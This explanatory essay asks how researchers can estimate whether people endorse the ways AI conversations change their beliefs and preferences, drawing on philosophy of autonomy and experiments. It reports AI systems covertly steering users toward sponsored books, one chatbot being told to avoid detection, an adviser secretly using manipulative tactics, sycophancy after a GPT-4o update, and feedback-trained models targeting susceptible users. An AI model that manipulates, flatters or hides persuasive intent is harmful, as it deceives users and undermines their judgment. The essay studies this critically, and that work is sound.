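# How to estimate whether people endorse the ways AI changes their beliefs and preferences

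## What does it mean to endorse an influence, and why can it only be estimated?

Conversations with AI systems change what people believe, want and choose. Endorsement means a person's approval of such a change, of the process that caused it, or of both. Persuasion experiments measure how much people changed, but not whether they would welcome or resent the change. Nobody can observe endorsement directly, so researchers estimate it from measurable proxies.

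Dana, an invented user, lives in a city that is about to vote on a ballot measure to raise the sales tax to pay for new bus lines. She rates her support at 50 on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favor). She then discusses the measure with an AI assistant for ten minutes. It gives her a cost per household, a ridership forecast, and a story about a nurse who has no way of getting to her night shifts. Afterwards, Dana rates her support at 70. She does not know that the company that runs the assistant has instructed it to argue for the measure.

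Researchers could use several methods to estimate whether Dana would approve. They could tell her about the instruction and see whether she stays at 70. Psychologists call this debriefing when they explain to participants, after an experiment, what was done to them and why. If Dana still holds her view after hearing the explanation, the view has her post-debrief endorsement. Researchers could also ask again in a month, or once the buses are running, which is delayed re-evaluation. Before the conversation, they could have asked whether she would agree to discuss the vote with an assistant that argues for one side, which is hypothetical prior consent. They could estimate what she would think after a balanced briefing and a weekend to consider it, which is an informed counterfactual judgment. They could show the transcript to an outside assessor, either a person or a model, that did not take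 part in the conversation. Or they could leave out Dana's opinion and check whether the ridership forecast was true. She can pass some of these tests without passing all of them, so later sections return to her case.

### Beliefs, preferences and choices

A twenty-point change on a support scale could come from a change in Dana's beliefs, her preferences, or both. A belief change is a change in what she thinks is true. For example, she thought the tax would cost her $200 a year and now thinks it would cost $60. A preference change is a change in what she wants or how much she wants it. Dana might have had the cost right all along and come to care more about the nurse than about the money. A change of choice is a change in what she does, such as voting yes. The support scale does not separate beliefs from preferences, and it does not record choices.

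*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, draws similar distinctions using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could lead this person to believe that a forest full of endangered species is degraded scrubland. It could describe the forest accurately but press them to rank economic needs above it, against their own values. Or the person could keep an accurate view of the forest and their own values but, short of time, let the assistant draft a public comment that does not match what they think. The paper uses "values" to mean deep principles that hold across situations, which is narrower than preferences in the ordinary sense, so Dana's liking for buses may or may not count as a value.

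Experiments have found that AI can change people's preferences and choices as well as their opinions. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to pick an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose right after the interaction, so recency may explain some of the effect, and the researchers followed up with a month-long experiment run with OpenAI. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalog, in which a fifth of the titles had been secretly marked as sponsored at random. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to push those titles.

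Which proxies are useful depends on whether the AI changed a belief or a preference. Anyone can check Dana's $60 figure against the city's budget, but they can't use a budget to check how much she should care about the nurse.

### Approval of what?

Dana can separately approve or disapprove of her new view, the process that produced it, and her decision to let this influencer affect her.

If Dana learns about the hidden instruction, goes through the city's figures herself and stays at 70, she endorses the view. She may still be angry about the process and say that she would have listened differently had she known. If the assistant had no instruction and laid out both sides fairly, Dana might reason her way to 70 and decide a month later that she was wrong. She would then reject the view without objecting to the process. She might also be content with both but conclude that a company with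 a stake in the result shouldn't advise her on a vote, even if it behaved well this time. People sometimes choose to be influenced, too. Somebody who signs up for a pushy exercise coach has endorsed the influencer, but may still resent the pushing.

Studies tend to test one of these, and the result is easy to mistake for evidence about the rest. Salvi and colleagues let readers keep their book or swap it for a dollar, then offered the same swap again after debriefing them. This tests whether readers stand by the choice, but a reader who keeps the book because it is good can still object to the chatbot that persuaded them to choose it.

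*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) aims to assess the process by which AI changes people's opinions. It compares the way AI conversations move opinion with the way deliberative polls move it. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same questions as before. This standard is appealing because people can accept the procedure without agreeing on which way opinion should go. But the comparison is based on where opinions ended up, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that an AI could produce the same opinions through a quite different process. So even a measure aimed at the process has to infer it from the resulting views.

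The endorsement described in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) is closest to approval of the influencer. The document, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, treats forms of reliance as acceptable if a person "would endorse on reflection" relying on the model in that way. Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. That person has decided to depend on the model for this and is happy to do so. Theories of autonomy disagree about which kind of approval matters, and about whether approval is enough.

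### Why effect size, satisfaction and a thumbs-up fall short

Either an accurate cost figure or an invented one could have moved Dana 20 points, so the size of a shift doesn't show whether she would endorse it. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models, most of them about policy proposals and a control group about travel. In the policy conversations, individual views moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for questions of US politics, and by 1.30 for questions about AI chatbots. Those averages alone are neither reassuring nor alarming. The influence looked fairly benign because average shifts tended to go the same way as in the earlier deliberative polls. A small effect doesn't show that people endorse the influence, since a person can reasonably object to a manipulative attempt that barely worked.

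In the book experiment, the size of the effect does provide some information. The researchers picked the sponsored titles at random, so the jump from 22% to 61% came from the chatbot's steering and not from better books. The jump doesn't show whether readers minded, and some of them presumably got a book they enjoyed.

Satisfaction ratings at least come from the person, but people cannot mark a conversation down for a tactic they missed. In the same experiment, readers who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than readers who used the search page, even when the chatbot was pushing sponsored titles. They were no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when its instructions also told it to hide what it was doing.

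People also like agreement. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated answers from a sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, about 9% higher in quality than answers from a non-sycophantic model. In the policy conversations, ratings were almost unrelated to influence. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and scored GPT-5 well below most of the others, yet Hewitt and colleagues found hardly any difference in how the models changed people's views.

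A thumbs-up is even weaker evidence of endorsement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart reaction on roughly 0.1% of messages. The hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. If Dana taps the heart, she may just be thanking the assistant for its patience. Sharma and colleagues also found above-average approval for conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs or values.

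These problems matter more because developers train models on ratings. A developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text and has it write responses to a prompt. Reward signals score the responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Some of those signals come from people, such as paid annotators who compare answers or users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer then trains a second model, usually called a reward model or preference model, to predict such judgments at scale. If Dana gives one-sided reassurance a thumbs-up, training on that rating will make the model produce more of it. A poor proxy for endorsement can therefore reward the influence it was meant to catch.

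OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in a real product. An April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but users in a small test liked it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks the clicks probably amplified the problem, but does not blame them alone.

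At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model to earn heart reactions and got 28% more of them from real users. When they pushed the training too far, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", a predictable failure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that even when only 2% of simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, models learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does. It is still a good reason to distrust average ratings, because a high average could hide the problem.

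### Why there is no direct measure

To ask Dana instead whether she approves, we have to specify what she knows, when she answers, and which version of her is answering.

Her knowledge matters because she might say yes now and no after hearing about the instruction. It is hard to say how much she should be told. Perhaps she should also hear that the opposing campaign runs its own assistant, or that the nurse in the story does not exist. Each disclosure could change her answer, and a poorly chosen one could itself mislead her. Timing also matters. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with AI models, then rated some of those conversations again about two days later, when some participants had tried the advice. A number of the ratings had changed.

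It is hardest to specify which Dana should answer. Dana at 50 cared about her tax bill and might have refused the conversation. Dana at 70 cares about the buses and is glad it happened, but she is judging with preferences the conversation may have given her. A Dana who has read everything is hypothetical, so we can only estimate her answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise the same difficulty about AI training, which treats preferences as fixed and independent of context. They argue that once a person's preferences change, it is unclear what aligning a system with that person would mean.

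Experiments cannot get around this, because once Dana has had the conversation, researchers can no longer ask the version of her who never had it. A control group shows where people like her would have ended up on average without the conversation. That is useful for measuring persuasion, but it doesn't show what Dana herself would have thought of the change.

Sharma and colleagues studied real users, whose authentic values rarely show up in a chat transcript. They therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They also searched for signs that it had done so, such as users writing that they regretted a message the AI had drafted for them. Regret was an unreliable sign, because most users who had adopted conspiracy theories with the AI's encouragement and acted on them kept believing them. If asked,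 those users would presumably say they endorse their new view. That answer would be sincere given what they know, but it would be strange to treat it as conclusive.

Each proxy in the table below fixes some of the details missing from the incomplete question and leaves the rest to assumption. Prior consent depends on how well people understand what they are agreeing to. Askell and Carlsmith include that condition in their definition of deception, which covers false beliefs that people "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Outside assessors may have facts that the user lacked. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI dialogues, gives them a scheme for comparing a conversation's stated intent with its hidden intent and for judging whether the influence benefits the user. In Dana's case, an assessor could read the company's instruction but would find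 it harder to learn what the nurse's story meant to her.

| Proxy | Who judges | When | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-debrief endorsement | The person who underwent the influence | Right after the debriefing | What the researchers did and why |
| Delayed re-evaluation | The person who underwent the influence | Hours to years later | Time to reflect, and often experience of the consequences |
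| Hypothetical prior consent | The same person, or similar people | Before the influence, or as if before it | A description of the technique, without knowing its effect on them |
| Informed counterfactual judgment | Researchers, who estimate what the person would think | No fixed moment | Better facts and more deliberation than the person had |
| Outside assessor | A person or model that did not undergo the influence | Usually afterwards | The transcript, sometimes the hidden instructions |
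| Truth of the resulting belief | Whoever checks the claim | Whenever evidence is available | Evidence about the claim, none about the person's approval |

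## Which theories of autonomy make endorsement the test?

Philosophers of personal autonomy, or self-government, have argued since the early 1970s about what makes a desire a person's own, and several of their answers depend on whether the person endorses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers rational thought, self-control and similar abilities. Authenticity means that the desires and values someone acts on are in some sense theirs. Dana was competent throughout her move from 50 to 70 on the bus tax, but it is an open question whether her new enthusiasm is her own or that of the company that instructed the assistant.

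On a reflective-endorsement theory, the enthusiasm is hers if she approves of it on reflection, while on a historical theory it is hers only if she acquired it in the right way. Researchers who choose a proxy for endorsement lean toward one of these views, even unintentionally.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known reflective-endorsement theory in a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand them better, but does not want to take it. Frankfurt uses the term second-order volition for wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. A student has a second-order volition if she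 wants her desire to study to win out over her desire to go out.

Frankfurt illustrated the theory with three addicts who have the same irresistible physical craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fights it without success. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with refraining, so when he gives in he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt concluded that he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped himself, because he wants to be moved by that desire. The third addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term he also applies to animals and small children.

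Suppose the nurse's story moves Dana to vote yes. Frankfurt would ask whether she wants it to. If she is glad she now votes with people like the nurse in mind, the preference is hers. If she thinks a sad story shouldn't decide a tax question but can't stop it from swaying her vote, she resembles the unwilling addict.

Approval may be too strict a test, though. "Identifying" with a desire could mean only admitting that one has it, and even an addict can do that with a craving he loathes. It could also mean approving of the desire, but people disapprove of many traits that are clearly their own. Dana may regret having been so stingy about her tax bill, even though the stinginess was hers.

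### What makes the approval one's own?

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked why second-order volitions should have any special authority. They are "themselves simply desires", so adding them to an inner conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person could be a wanton about them too, and not care which one prevailed. If Dana's wish to support the buses is hers because she approves of it, then her approval, which is also a desire, needs a further approval to make it hers, and so on without end. If the series stops at an attitude that needs no approval, it is unclear why the original wish needed any.

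Frankfurt anticipated this objection in 1971. He argued that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with a desire, because a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no question open. Watson replied that this arbitrarily forbids further questions. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt compared the commitment to checking a sum. A person could recheck a sum forever, and stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but it isn't arbitrary to stop because she is confident that every further check would give the same answer. Similarly, a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire when she has no conflicting doubts and expects more reflection to change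 nothing.

He revised the account again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes the result as satisfaction with one's motives, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Satisfaction is not a further judgment, so it doesn't need another judgment to support it, which probably stops the regress. But this change makes endorsement a weaker test of influence. People can be confident of a sum they got wrong, and they can feel no restlessness because somebody has soothed it away, as when an assistant talks Dana out of every doubt.

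Watson preferred to drop the levels and distinguish desiring from valuing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child, or a losing squash player to smash his opponent's face with the racquet, without placing any value on doing so. Roughly, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. People usually ask first what is worth doing, and only then want the matching desire to prevail. Watson added that a desire can affect someone's judgment while it lasts, so that they regret its influence in a cooler moment. It is therefore worth asking Dana again once the nurse's story has faded, though this won't help if the conversation also changed what she thinks worthwhile in her cool moments.

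### How the person came to approve

Gerald Dworkin added a condition on the approval itself. In his early account, an autonomous person identifies with their motives and also has procedural independence, meaning that nothing has subverted the reflection that led them to identify. Hypnosis, deception and subliminal messages subvert that reflection, while good teaching changes how people think without subverting it. Procedural independence puts no limits on what people may want, and Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously choose a life of taking orders. The condition is sensible, but researchers still have to work out which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, and they can't do that from Dana's approval.

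According to historical theorists, autonomy depends on more than a person's current state of mind, and certain kinds of manipulation in the person's past rule it out. Mogensen describes this general idea in *Once More Without Feeling*.

John Christman's test considers how a desire developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. The person must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have disabled their ability to reflect. His later version tests for alienation. A desire is not autonomous if the person, after learning how it arose and thinking it over in a variety of conditions, would feel and judge that it has no place in the life they recognize as theirs. Alienation here is stronger than regret, and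 a person can pass without warmly approving of the desire. Dana passes if she hears about the hidden instruction, thinks it over and doesn't mind, but she fails if her concern for the buses starts to feel like something the company put there.

Alfred Mele's case of Ann and Beth, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, is the standard argument that present endorsement is not enough. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but has concluded after years of careful thought that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, and ordinary persuasion has failed. He hires psychologists to work out Ann's values, and brainwashers who secretly install those values in Beth and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now loves working long days. When she reflects on her priorities, she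 endorses them exactly as Ann does. The argument runs as follows:

1. If present endorsement is enough for autonomy, then two people with the same desires, values and attitudes toward them are equally autonomous.
2. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth are alike in these respects.
3. Ann's devotion to her work is autonomous.
4. If present endorsement is enough, Beth's devotion is therefore autonomous too.
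5. But it isn't, because the dean replaced values that she had worked out for herself.
6. So present endorsement is not enough.

More reflection won't help Beth, because she would use her new values to assess those same values. The relevant difference between the two women is in their pasts, so a test has to examine their histories. Philosophers who agree with Mele say the problem is "bypassing". *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the bypassed capacities as those for critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. The dean changed Beth's values without engaging any of these capacities.

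Christman's test may not catch what happened to Beth. If somebody tells her about the dean, she may be horrified, or she may be so devoted to philosophy that she thanks him. Christman could answer that the brainwashing still distorts her reflection, but an outsider would have to establish that, because Beth can't feel the distortion.

### What defenders of present endorsement reply

Frankfurt would deny step 5. Taylor Cyr calls Frankfurt's theory "structuralist", because all that matters is the structure of the person's mind when they act. In a footnote to the 1971 article, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict. He thought that both people might be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, like two people who flip different switches for the same light at the same moment. On this view, the dean did something terrible to Beth, but the values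 are now hers.

Defenders can add that nobody chooses the influences that form them. Ann's love of work presumably came from her genes, her parents and her teachers. If causes outside Beth's control disqualify her, it is hard to see why Ann's don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), incompatibilists apply the same standard to both. They hold that nobody governs themselves if causes beyond their control determine their motives, and they think mind control only makes this general problem vivid.

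The test can also stay internal but cover a longer period. Some theorists tie self-government to long-term plans or lasting cares, and Beth's new life breaks with both. On this view, the dean's intervention undermines Beth's self-government, but a sudden and sincere religious conversion would also undermine the convert's.

Many compatibilists, who think people can be free even if prior causes determine what they do, reply instead that manipulated agents seem unfree because manipulation harms their psychological and volitional capacities. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, contrasts this with the incompatibilist explanation that such agents lack ultimate control. The harm explanation works well for crude brainwashing but is less convincing for Beth, who reasons as well as Ann does.

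Most people share the intuition about Beth. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) says her treatment seems to undermine her autonomy, though it acknowledges that some may disagree. Frankfurt's position is consistent and may even be right about responsibility, but it is little use for judging influence, because a sufficiently thorough manipulator's influence would always pass his test.

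The historical view has trouble with smaller influences. Bypassing is probably common, and it need not cancel a person's responsibility. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months and feels a few moderate cravings every day. If someone had planted one of those cravings, Carl could still resist it, and he would still be responsible if he gave in. A ten-minute conversation about a bus tax is much more like Carl's case than Beth's, because it leaves Dana with most of her old values, which she can use to criticize the new one.

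### Preferences that fit the circumstances

A preference can have a suspicious history even if nobody manipulated the person who holds it. In Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. He distinguishes it from learning because the fox has discovered nothing about the grapes. The fox's preference changed to relieve the discomfort of wanting what he can't have, through what Elster calls a "blind psychic process". If asked, the fox would sincerely say he is content.

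The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* collects human cases. Martha Nussbaum describes women in India who stay with violent husbands, some of whom regard the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Thomas Hill's fictional Deferential Wife wears what her husband likes, moves for his job and treats her interests as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that she seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, so on Frankfurt's theory she is autonomous. Many feminist philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept.

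Relational theorists respond by looking at a person's social conditions as well as her attitudes. Some claim that these conditions affect autonomy causally. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, whose 2000 collection brought the approach together, emphasize that relationships, class and race shape people. Oppression can weaken the self-respect and self-trust that a person needs to form her own point of view. Marina Oshana makes the stronger claim that social conditions are part of what autonomy is. She holds that autonomous people have real power over the important choices in their lives. A slave lacks that power, however contented he is, so endorsing his situation cannot make him autonomous.

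People often treat autonomy as the reason not to interfere with someone's choices, so Oshana's view weakens oppressed women's protection against interference by calling them non-autonomous. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that theories which require idealized social conditions end up recommending actions that reinforce oppression. Uma Narayan likewise objects to portraying women who live under restrictive customs as dupes. Unlike the fox, the community of Sufi Pirzadi women she describes in India have thought about the trade-off. They know that seclusion limits their education and mobility, and that veiling brings them standing.

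The causal version is easier to accept, and it is enough to raise a problem for surveys. If Dana relies on the assistant because her local newspaper has closed, her contentment with its advice may be real but still result from a lack of alternatives. Asking how content she is won't reveal this, but it might show if she is given another good source and researchers see whether she still prefers the assistant.

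### Influence without approval, and approval without legitimacy

Whereas theories of autonomy start from the person, philosophical work on manipulation starts from the influence. It supports a more radical position, that endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient for an influence to be legitimate. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) surveys the main definitions. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance because it is hidden. Others define it as trickery, which gives people false beliefs, misplaced emotions or bad reasons. Still others define it as pressure, such as nagging and guilt trips, which is often open. Noggle's own Mistake Account combines the last two, defining manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty mental state or pressuring them into acting against their own better judgment,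 whether or not they approve of the influence.

Approval is not enough, because a successful trick often produces it. Iago persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello thinks his jealousy is entirely justified. Dana may likewise approve of being moved by a nurse who does not exist. Noggle also discusses the case of Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Tonya would probably be grateful, and Irving may have done the right thing overall, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her.

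Approval doesn't seem necessary either. In another version, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. She will never endorse this, but most people would excuse him. This extreme example shows that a good enough cause can justify manipulation, but not quite that the influence was unobjectionable in itself. Graphic warnings about smoking are a clearer example. Noggle doubts that they are manipulative, even when they contain no new information. If the warnings are accurate, a smoker who hates them has no obvious complaint.

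A defender of endorsement can answer some of these examples by requiring better-informed approval. Othello would disown his jealousy if he knew about Iago, and the smoker may resent the picture but admit on reflection that it is fair. Beth is a harder case, because she may remain just as devoted to philosophy even with full information.

Philosophers disagree about how manipulation relates to autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not always reject manipulation. She thinks courtship may require some. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On Gibert's view, we would ask whether the company owed Dana a disclosure, and Dana's feelings about it afterwards would not settle the answer.

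Noggle also points out that an algorithm that tries many kinds of content and keeps whatever increases sales or votes could arrive at tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether these tactics count as manipulation when nobody intended them. Such tactics also complicate debriefing, because there may be no intention to reveal if a tactic emerged from training on clicks, whereas researchers can tell Dana about a hidden instruction.

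### Which proxy each theory favors

Under Frankfurt's theory, a researcher would ask Dana what she thinks of her preference on reflection. The researcher would not need to tell her about the instruction, because the theory doesn't consider where her preference came from. Christman's later test is very close to post-debrief endorsement, since Dana has to judge the preference in light of how it arose. Recording only whether she stays at 70 after the debrief captures just part of that test. She might stay at 70 out of consistency and still feel that the view isn't hers, so the researcher should also ask whether it feels like her own.

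| Theorist | What makes a preference or influence acceptable | Closest proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The person wholeheartedly wants the preference to move them | Asking the person after reflection, with or without a debriefing |
| Watson | The preference matches what they value in a cool moment | Delayed re-evaluation |
| Dworkin | They identify with it, and nothing subverted their reflection | Asking after reflection, plus an outside assessor of the process |
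| Christman | They would not feel alienated from it on learning its history | Post-debrief endorsement |
| Mele | The influence did not bypass their capacity to assess their values | An outside assessor with a record of the process |
| Elster | It is not an unconscious adjustment to narrow options | Informed counterfactual judgment, or asking again once there are more options |
| Oshana | They have real power over the important choices in their life | An outside assessor of the person's circumstances |
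| Noggle | The influence does not work by inducing a mistake | Truth of the resulting belief, plus an outside assessor of emotion and pressure |

Hypothetical prior consent is closest to Christman's 1991 test, which concerns whether the person would have resisted the process had they been paying attention. Hypothetical prior consent and a debriefing can give different results. Suppose Dana would have refused the conversation beforehand but doesn't mind the hidden instruction afterwards. Her refusal would count against the influence under Christman's 1991 test, but her lack of alienation would count in its favor under his later one, provided that the conversation had not impaired her ability to reflect.

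Most of these theories are about desires and values, so they fit Dana's beliefs about the cost of the tax less well. Noggle's account fits those beliefs better, because a false belief is a mistake whether or not she is happy to hold it.

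## Do people stand by a change once they are told how it was produced?

Post-debrief endorsement is the proxy that comes closest to asking people directly whether they endorse a change. Their answers depend heavily on what the researchers reveal and what they let people do about it.

A complete study of Dana would have five steps:

1. Researchers record her support for the bus tax, which is 50.
2. She talks to the assistant for ten minutes.
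3. They record her support again, and it is 70.
4. They tell her how the assistant influenced her.
5. They record her support a third time.

If Dana returns to 50 instead of staying at 70, she has disowned the change. A drop to 35 would suggest that she is reacting to the news that she was steered, since removing the assistant's influence should only bring her back to 50.

Researchers can reveal three kinds of fact in step 4. They can reveal the intent by telling Dana that the company instructed the assistant to argue for the tax. This gives her a reason to distrust the source, but it doesn't show that any of the arguments were bad. They can reveal the tactics, for instance that the assistant mentioned the nurse because the company expected one person's story to move her more than statistics would. Dana can then consider whether she is happy to have changed her mind that way. Or they can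 reveal which claims were false, as researchers have done after using a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories. If Dana's rating drops to 55 when she learns that the ridership forecast was double the city's own, she is responding sensibly to losing some evidence. She might have lowered it just as much after an honest mistake, so researchers can't infer much from the drop about whether she objects to being persuaded.

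If a debriefing reveals everything at once, researchers can't tell which fact changed a participant's answer. They could separate the effects by telling randomly chosen groups different facts.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues had readers choose between their e-book and a dollar, both before and after a debriefing that explained the experiment and showed which books were sponsored. Readers would get whatever they chose the second time, so they had something to lose. The 5,495 e-books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average.

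The researchers randomly assigned the 2,012 readers to one of five versions of the shop. One had the search page, and another had the persuasive chatbot. A third had a chatbot that showed the sponsored title first but used the ordinary catalog descriptions for every book. The last two used the persuasive chatbot, one with a warning and "Sponsored" labels and the other with the chatbot instructed to avoid detection.

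| Version of the shop | Picked a sponsored book | Kept their book before debriefing | Kept their book after debriefing | Switched from book to dollar | Switched from dollar to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 people | 1 person |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 people | 5 people |
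| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 people | 3 people |
| Persuasive chatbot avoiding detection | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 people | 3 people |

The share of readers who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the debriefing would make no difference. Despite these drops, they conclude that readers largely stood by the choices that persuasion produced.

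Only about 35% of all participants kept their book the first time, so a fall of 5 points is a net loss of roughly one keeper in seven. Of the 404 readers with the persuasive chatbot, 152 kept their book at first and 252 took the dollar. After the debriefing, 26 of the 152 (17%) gave up their book and five of the 252 switched to keeping theirs, leaving a net loss of 21 readers, or 5.2% of the 404.

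To estimate endorsement, we need to know how many people reversed their choice, as well as how the total changed. On the search page, ten readers gave up their book and five took theirs back, so fifteen people changed their minds but the net loss was only five. If ten had moved each way, the keep rate would have stayed the same, and we could easily have concluded that nobody minded.

The test also provides little evidence about the 252 readers who took the dollar before they knew about the steering. Some may have been furious when they found out, but they no longer had a book to give up. The size of the bonus also affects how many readers still have a book at that point. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the money when the researchers offered $2. At 10 cents, most people would probably have kept their book, and the same debriefing might have changed more decisions or fewer.

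Salvi and colleagues do not report the reversals separately for readers who picked a sponsored book and readers who picked an unsponsored one. This is a serious gap because 157 of the 404 readers who used the persuasive chatbot picked an unsponsored book, and the debriefing in effect told them that they had resisted. If the 152 keepers picked sponsored books at the same rate as everyone else who used that chatbot, about 93 of them had one. The published results are consistent with 28% of those 93 rejecting their book, if all 26 people who gave up their book came from this group, and with 17%, if the reversals were spread evenly across all the keepers.

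A dollar is also a strange alternative to offer. When Salvi and colleagues analyzed the conversations, the best predictors of a sponsored pick were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. Readers therefore didn't get a fair description of the alternatives, and learning which book was sponsored doesn't give them one. Someone who would now rather have a different novel might still prefer the sponsored one to a dollar, and would count as standing by the choice. It would have been better to let readers pick again from a list with neutral descriptions.

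### Thinking less of the advice

Researchers can also ask people what they think of the advice that influenced them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people to discuss a topic of their choice with an AI adviser. The adviser secretly tried to move them toward a harmful belief about the topic, such as that overworking leads to better outcomes. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Participants rated how true the belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

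For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM pointed out the adviser's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points toward the adviser's goal, compared with 15.3 points for the other 250, who used an ordinary chat window.

The researchers then told both groups that they had prompted the adviser to manipulate and revealed its hidden incentive. Participants rated the advice before and after this debriefing on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

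| Statement | Ordinary chat, before and after debriefing | Chat with DISARM, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91, then 3.93 | 3.76, then 3.15 |
| The advice was well-rounded | 4.54, then 3.66 | 3.20, then 2.73 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30, then 5.28 | 5.55, then 5.85 |
| The advice could help | 4.74, then 4.09 | 3.70, then 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24, then 3.63 | 3.23, then 2.81 |

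After learning the truth, people who had used the ordinary chat rated the advice about one point less accurate and one point more biased. Their intention to act on it fell less, by about 0.6 points.

These ratings measure what people thought of the advice, not whether they endorsed the change in their own belief. A participant could easily conclude that the adviser was dishonest and still believe that overwork pays off. Smith and colleagues asked participants to rate the belief again after the conversation but not after the debriefing, so we know that the ordinary-chat group moved 15 points toward the adviser's goal and later thought less of its advice, but not whether they moved back. Repeating the belief question at the end would have shown whether they did.

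The researchers also asked whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong, which is much closer to asking about approval of the process. They did not publish the answers.

### Resentment and the wish to please

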